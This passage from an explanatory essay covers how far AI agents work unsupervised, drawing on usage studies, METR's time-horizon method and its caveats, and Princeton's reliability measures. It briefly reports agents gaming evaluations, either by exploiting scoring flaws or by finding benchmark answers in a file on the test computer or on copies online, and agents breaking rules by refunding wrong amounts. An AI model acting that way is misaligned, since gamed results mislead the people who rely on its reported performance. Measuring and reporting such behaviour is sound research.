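The last piece of evidence is a comparison with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic uses the comparison to support its conclusion, despite warning that the numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Claude Code's is the time the agent took. If an agent finished five hours of human work in 20 minutes, it would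 show the full ability METR measured in a turn well under 42 minutes.

Even a perfect comparison would not account for the harm that errors cause. A 50% chance of success may be fine for a bug fix that tests can check, but a shop would be unwise to let an agent pay refunds with that success rate. The shop would be right to give the agent less freedom than it could technically use.

Later evidence on the claim is mixed. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, which would support the claim if quality held up and the mode didn't mainly attract people who were already keen users. Baumann and colleagues found that in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept, that code introduced roughly 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they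 wrote with an agent. It also cost more, at a median of $2.71 per 100 lines compared with $0.92 for joint work. The projects people hand over entirely may differ from their other projects, so greater autonomy may not be the cause. A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to closer or looser supervision, then compare the finished work.

### Agents inside businesses

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked beyond programming to work that is harder to check with tests. They interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on 86 systems in regular use or on trial across 26 fields, including finance and healthcare.

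Of the 60 systems for which the relevant question was answered, 68% ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five. (The paper's summary gives the first figure as "at most 10".) Builders had chosen these limits, and told the researchers they did so to keep systems reliable, because agents' plans varied and errors grew as tasks became more complex. Some teams let an agent read data but not change anything. One such agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers.

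Many of these systems are barely agents in the sense used here. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. An insurance system, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. The model could make choices only within each stage. Only one case allowed open-ended exploration, in an isolated environment with automatic checks on the results.

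However, a system that takes few steps may still run with nobody watching. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. A system that handled 500 insurance requests overnight, taking four steps on each, would work unsupervised but still count among the most restricted in the survey.

The study ended in November 2025, and its participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks, so its percentages shouldn't be taken as current rates for industry. Ten steps is also about the average number of actions each prompt set off in the Claude Code programming sessions up to April 2026, though the average was over 100 in about 2% of sessions. However, a programmer can usually let the agent continue, while many business systems have a built-in limit.

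### What changed during 2026

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that people gave OpenAI's Codex increasingly big jobs. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those hours from the wording of requests in a small sample. A big request also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent worked alone for long. Users tended to start with their largest request and follow it with narrower ones, which suggests that they were steering the agent between turns.

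About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two tasks at once in the week the researchers examined. Inside OpenAI, where staff can use as much computing as they like, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and they describe its staff's use as the frontier rather than the norm.

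The data that Baumann and colleagues gathered, which run into September 2026, support the same conclusion. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, and the 99.9th percentile turn lasted almost an hour. The developers in this data had all agreed to publish their sessions, so they are probably keener on agents than most. Yet in the survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The developers surveyed often wanted agents to stop at certain points, such as before changes to critical code (65%) or when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

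Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for evidence that agents work when people don't. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday should account for about 14% of businesses' weekly token use. Among customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

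The figures are better evidence of when work starts than of whether people supervise it. As a reader pointed out in reply, customers also send requests mainly on weekdays, so an agent that handled every request alone would still be busiest from Monday to Friday. The falling share is evidence against the idea that companies are rapidly switching to agents that generate their own work all week.

All the studies of coding sessions leave out the kind of use where independent agents would be easiest to find. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions excluded "headless" use, in which a program or a single typed command starts Claude Code and no conversation follows. Anthropic says this non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity, but it has not yet developed a way to measure it. If the shop's own software called the agent every time a test failed at night, those runs wouldn't appear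 in the figures.

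## How long a task agents can finish alone

Usage figures mostly reflect what people let agents do. To measure what agents can do, METR gives them tasks to finish without help. It reports the result as a *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new tasks whose answers software can check.

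The hours measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and need to look up less information.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts the task as two hours long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on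 228 tasks and 26 models. People had typically made about four attempts at each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each agent then makes six separate attempts at every task, within limits on tokens and time. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR's staff review suspicious successes in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

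Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes people t minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the *log-odds* of success, which is zero when p is 50%. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The curve crosses 50% where α = β log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

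An agent with α = 4.74 and an illustrative slope of β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2^7.9, or about 240 minutes. A one-hour task is a quarter as long, or two doublings shorter, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%.

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
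| 64 hours | 8% |

This agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It fails about one in twelve 15-minute tasks, and it sometimes completes tasks much longer than its horizon.

An agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first put at a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only task length mattered. Retrying therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests, because a task the agent has failed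 is often one it can't do.

METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because each problem can be solved separately. Likewise, the shop's agent doesn't need a long horizon to handle 500 refunds in a night, but it would need one to trace a fault through the whole payment system, where each fix exposes a new problem that the agent can understand only if it remembers the earlier ones.

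### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon had by then been doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

Models then began to get too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. With the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. When an agent completes nearly every task in the set, a few hard tasks determine where its curve crosses 50%. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

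The November update replaced this set of tasks with a harder one. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

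It's hard to tell from the new doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) whether progress has sped up. In January, METR estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 but 89 days for those released since 2024, so the choice of starting year makes more difference than the November update does. The choice of tasks also matters, since the same two figures were 165 and 109 days with the previous task set.

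The models did worse on work that required judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the November results don't suggest that judgement has stalled. But a program can't mark a proposal for a new evaluation as right or wrong, so this kind of work has no equivalent of the 27-hour figure.

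### How exact the hours are

The horizon depends on how long tasks take people, and those times are uncertain. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to include that uncertainty, the confidence intervals on the horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a calculated horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62 hours.

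METR also leaves out failed human attempts. If two people finish a task in three hours and a third gives up after eight, METR's average is three hours, although the task is evidently harder than that for some professionals. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%, so this error makes agents look less capable than they are.

The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor. For example, horizons of one and four hours might become 2.3 and 9.2 hours, which are still two doublings apart. But an error that affected long tasks more than short ones would change the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks are too short and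 real growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, but it would need a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart.

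This criticism mostly affects the earlier part of the trend. The estimates changed most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the new curves for the strongest models nearly match METR's. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. They also calculated a general ability score for each model, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much better models have become at software tasks, even where the minutes and hours are somewhat off.

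Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant now. The tasks in their data took people 30 hours at most, and they see no reason to assume the straight line continues beyond that. The 27-hour result is close to that limit and comes from a new set of tasks, so someone would need to repeat the check on the new data.

Time horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices would lower some 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise some 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed four times in five, by up to 100%. Correcting one mistake in METR's method had already cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall even if the model hasn't become worse at anything. METR uses the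 same two numbers, α and β, for the whole curve, so improvement at only very long tasks makes the curve flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon.

All this makes forecasts less reliable than the steady doubling time suggests. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year, a 27-hour horizon would reach 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, by November 2027. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable models of growth to METR's earlier data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

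### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

METR's tasks are designed to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. This is fair to both people and agents, but a lot of work lacks these features. The people METR times also know nothing about the project in advance, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The shop's owner, who wrote the refund software, might fix the discount bug in 20 minutes. A contractor who had never seen the code might take two hours, which would be closer to METR's figure. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

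The horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR used. In 2025, METR looked at other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes a person doesn't predict an agent's success well enough for a horizon to mean much. As evidence, Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's result for tasks about understanding video and work by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of paid tasks. The shop therefore learns very little about whether an agent can settle an argument with a supplier from the agent's 27-hour horizon in software.

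Mathematics gives a better fit. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to problems that combine mathematics and programming, and also tried a formula in which success declines exponentially with human time. Both formulas gave similar model rankings and horizons. Even so, the paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, since they depend on who supplied the times and which problems were included.

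Automatic scoring may matter more than the subject of the task. METR asked the maintainers of open-source projects to judge code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. Because the same work received both grades, differences in difficulty or subject can't explain the gap. A fix for the discount bug could pass every test and still copy the same calculation into four places, or rewrite a file the owner wanted left alone. METR adds that better prompting or human feedback might make the agents more useful than this result suggests, though feedback from a maintainer is human intervention.

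Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, a combination of many benchmarks.

This is hard to reconcile with a 27-hour horizon only if the horizon is meant to cover all work. Epoch's tasks came from a working organisation, and an employee's standard is demanding. A pass mark like this also doesn't show how close the models came. A draft that a colleague could correct in ten minutes fails just as a useless one does, even though it would save a lot of time. But the distinction matters less to somebody who wants to leave an agent completely alone, because in both cases a person has to read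 the draft and decide what to do with it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the largest gap between benchmarks and practice, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. It finds that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the METR-based estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

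The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours was converted from Epoch's index, not measured by METR. It looks much too high for 80% success, because METR's own measurements two months later, in November, reached only 27 hours at 50% success. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks inside the companies may have been impossible for anyone. Still, even a tenth of the converted figure would be more than 13 times OpenAI's. Naam explains the gap by arguing that benchmarks favour work that a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. METR agrees at least in part. It found that its agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result.

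### Proofs that took agents weeks

The longest jobs agents have completed are in mathematics. In October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of agents wrote in 24 days. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups (the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry), and the human proof is about 15,000 pages long. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

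These successes don't establish horizons of months or years, even though a person would need far longer than 24 days to translate 15,000 pages. A horizon is based on the success rate over many tasks, and each of these is a single success that a company chose to announce. The work also divides more easily than METR's tasks do. Once the team has agreed on the definitions and the main intermediate results, different agents can prove different results at the same time. The parts aren't fully independent, though, because the definitions have to fit together across the whole project.

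The agents did not work entirely alone either. Axiom Math's staff directed theirs, and one researcher at Anthropic was in charge of the Fermat project. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had existing proofs to follow, although the work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published proof of the classification. People did not have to check every line, which would have been impractical for projects of this size. A *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones, did it for them.

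The checker also lets the agent correct mistakes during the run. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without any checks, its chance of getting all 1,000 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If a program rejects each wrong step immediately and the agent can always correct it by trying again, the agent finishes after about 1,010 attempts. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it corrects each mistake before later steps build on it.

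The shop's tests can show within seconds whether the discount bug is fixed, but most jobs have no check that quick and complete. If the owner asks an agent to write a fairer refund policy, she may not know for a year whether customers like it, and even then a change in sales could have other causes. The agent could work on the policy for as long as it worked on the code, but it would get no sign during the run if it had gone wrong.

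Quick checks also help developers train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. The horizons on METR's chart come from the kind of work where agents have had the most practice and the clearest feedback.

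A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians meant. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line. The classification needs much more care because its statement has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. In the shop, the owner's tests take the place of the statement. If none of them includes an order with two discount codes, the agent can pass them all and still refund the wrong amount on such orders.

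## Why a high success rate is not reliability

A common argument against letting agents work unsupervised is that small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of 95% per step, at which the chance of finishing a 20-step job is 36%.

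The arithmetic is correct if every error is final, but agents can repair some of theirs, like the wrong field name in the discount fix. If an agent repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps becomes 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
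| Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

Repairing nine errors in ten therefore leaves as few errors as using a model that makes a tenth as many. But agents catch some errors far more easily than others. A wrong field name stops the program at once. If the agent misreads the returns policy and pays a customer £30 instead of the £40 owed, the payment still goes through, and the shop may not find out until the customer complains.

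The argument also requires errors to be independent, so that a mistake at step 10 doesn't change the chance of one at step 11. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in 100 from the start and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other 99. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, yet it finishes 99% of its jobs. Dependence can also make an agent finish fewer jobs, because a mistake stays in the context and the model may build on it, which makes it harder to repair. So accuracy per step doesn't determine how often an agent finishes a long job. It is safer to measure how success on whole tasks falls as they get longer.

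### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. In METR's first results, agents behaved roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines in the way a radioactive substance decays:

success rate = 2^(−t / H)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and H is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* offers one rationale, that a task consists of a series of steps and failing any of them can end the attempt. This is the compounding argument again, with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

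Rearranging the formula gives H × log₂(1/q) as the task length at which an agent reaches a success rate of q. This is 0.32 × H for 80% and 0.0145 × H for 99%. On this model, the 27-hour horizon in the November results of Kinniment and colleagues would shrink to 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

METR's 80% time horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. In August 2025, METR reported that GPT-5 could complete 137-minute tasks 50% of the time and 25-minute tasks 80% of the time. With a constant failure rate, the 80% figure would be 44 minutes. Metavert lists METR's figures for six later models.

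| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon METR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
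| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

The constant rate predicts too long a horizon for all six later models, though no single row is conclusive. Four of the six predictions fall inside METR's 95% confidence interval, and the errors aren't fully independent, because the models attempted largely the same tasks and METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. Still, anyone who used the constant rate to decide how much work to hand over would have handed over too much.

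Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data, which added one number, k, to the formula:

success rate = 2^(−(t / H)^k)

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. Every model had k below 1, mostly around 0.6. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 × H, which would be 21 minutes for GPT-5, much closer to METR's 25. The estimate of k for people was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

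The data can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, because they compare tasks of different lengths and record only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the failure rate appear to fall even if it were constant within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. Then 26% of runs fail in the first ten minutes, 18% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten, and 11% of those left fail in the ten after that, because runs on the hard tasks tend to fail earlier, leaving mostly easy ones. METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others makes this explanation plausible.

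All three curves below pass through 50% at 27 hours, but they differ modestly at 80% and hugely at 99%.

| Curve | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, with an illustrative slope of 0.6 | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |

Ord reports an even larger gap in the real data, where the 99% horizon from the falling-rate curve was a twentieth of that from METR's type of curve. Both curves fitted the data about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the falling-rate curve as the more natural explanation of failure, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

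METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If one task in 100 has a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent scores 99%. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been similar to each other. If so, agents are improving at every success rate, but the ratio between the length of tasks they can complete half the time and the length they can complete nearly always stays about the same.

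The shop would have the same difficulty checking its own refund agent. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trial refunds without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the owner would need about 300 trial refunds with no failures, and the trials would have to resemble real customers' requests.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

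Two agents can have the same success rate but suit different jobs. Suppose both succeed in 80% of runs. The steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run.

| Agent | Succeeds at least once in five tries | Succeeds five times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% of tasks | 80% of tasks |
| Erratic | 99.97% | 33% |

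Researchers call the first measure *pass@k* and the second *pass^k*, where k is the number of tries. If the erratic agent's success rate on each try is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, so a developer can make the same agent look excellent or poor by choosing which to report.

The erratic agent is the better choice for the discount bug, because tests can identify a working fix among several attempts. Refunds suit the steady agent better, because each customer's request gets only one attempt. If five customers return the same broken kettle, there is a 67% chance that the erratic agent mishandles at least one of the returns. The steady agent would treat all five alike, so its errors would be easy to predict.

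Average success rates also hide differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how unevenly coding agents perform in the company's own AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. A research manager who knows these separate rates, rather than only the 46%, can delegate the checks and keep people on the inference code. The manager would still want to know whether the agent succeeds on the same quarter of the inference tasks each time.

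### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University developed twelve measures of how reliable agents are. The measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers adapted these four properties from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, which treat reliability as several properties that can vary separately.

*Consistency* is whether an agent does the same thing when somebody runs the same task again. To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers run each task several times, take the share of successes, p, and average this quantity over all tasks:

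(2p − 1)²

A task with five successes in five runs has p = 1 and scores 1. Four successes give p = 0.8 and a score of 0.36, and three give p = 0.6 and a score of 0.04. The formula is equivalent to 1 − 4p(1 − p), which compares the variation between runs with the maximum possible for pass-or-fail results. The score measures only how consistent the agent is, so a task it fails every time also scores 1.

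Other measures compare the steps the agent took in different runs. An agent might fix the discount bug twice, but write the test before changing the code in one run and after in the other. The study scores the mix of actions separately from their order, and also scores how much the runs vary in time and cost. An auditor may want every run to follow the same order, whereas someone using an agent to brainstorm would want different ideas each time. The study allows users to leave out measures that don't suit their purpose.

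*Robustness* is whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. If an agent solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% after somebody rewords the instructions, it scores 72/80 = 0.9. The researchers calculate the same ratio for tool failures and changes in data format, and cap each ratio at 1.

*Predictability* is how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it succeeded. After each task, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibration* compares those ratings with actual success, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where its confidence is 80. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

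An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. If the refund agent is right 70% of the time and rates every refund 70, its ratings are accurate on average, but they don't help an employee find the 30 wrong refunds in 100. Discrimination matters more for dividing work between the agent and a person. If the agent had good discrimination, an employee could review the 40 refunds with the lowest ratings and catch most of the errors, even if all the ratings were too high.

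The study combines both properties in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. It subtracts this average from 1 so that higher is better. The agent that always gives 70 scores 0.79. An agent that is right equally often but gives 95 to every correct refund and 30 to every wrong one scores 0.97.

*Safety* has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does when it happens. The score is

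1 − (chance of a violation × average severity)

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, and the average severity of those violations is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its safety score would be 0.97, which sounds excellent, but a shop with 1,000 refunds a month would have 60 violations. The researchers leave safety out of the overall score, which averages the other three scores, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

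### What happened when Princeton tested 15 models

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files or run code. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. A τ-bench task counts as a success only if the database ends in the right state. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

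Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random token choice where they could, so any remaining variation in those models came from other sources, such as rounding that depends on how busy a server is. In further runs, they used GPT-4o to reword each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users ("latest census pls"). They also changed formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, and made tool calls fail, most often by timing out.

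Accuracy rose steadily across the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the agent has fewer ways to go wrong on the airline tasks because its tools are fixed, whereas on GAIA it can go anywhere on the web.

Agents still often failed tasks they could solve. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.85 if it gave the same outcome every time on 77% of tasks and split four to one on the other 23%. That might be a nuisance for a programmer who reruns failed jobs, but for an airline, the outcome of nearly a quarter of requests would depend partly on luck. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen, because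 it failed consistently.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and frequently less so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. That would also explain why agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA, and for most models they became harder to predict as the tasks got harder. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than others, though they gained less in reliability than in accuracy.

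Most agents coped well with technical faults, but many did worse after a simple rewording of the task. The design of the fault test may explain part of this difference. The test software made one call in five fail, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or roughly 2% of all calls, would have reached the agent. Agents had no similar protection from badly typed requests. High scores on the fault test are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

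The results for predictability are mixed. Recent models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. It improved on the airline tasks, but from a low level. For most models, keeping only the highest-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than picking answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

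The tracker's most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time but scores 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than guessing. That agent and two others that are about 79% accurate have adjusted Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. An equally accurate agent that reported 80% confidence on every task would do better, scoring 0.84. If a shop's agent discriminated as poorly as the tracker's most accurate one, an employee who checked only the refunds it was unsure about would miss many of the bad ones.

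Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the error the shop would worry about. GPT-4o judged both the violations and their severity, and its judgements may be unreliable too.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The finding that reliability barely rose depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of it, and even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness, so that third had almost no room to improve, while accuracy had plenty. Although the overall scores on the tracker run only from 0.69 to 0.87, the top agent is less than half as far from a perfect score as the bottom one. The separate measures are more informative than the total, and they fit the researchers' narrower point that consistency and discrimination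 have lagged.

Five runs is also a small sample. An agent that succeeded or failed at random with equal odds would average 0.2 for outcome consistency, not zero, because five runs can never split evenly and sometimes all have the same result. With 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points. Each benchmark used only one harness, and a harness that checks the agent's work might produce quite different scores.

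Earlier versions of the study had more serious problems. The first formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task where even one run's outcome differed from the others, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Readers pointed out this mistake, and the researchers also discovered that agents could find the answers to GAIA questions in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer appears both accurate and consistent. The final version corrects the formula and blocks these routes, so its figures supersede those in the widely circulated preprint.

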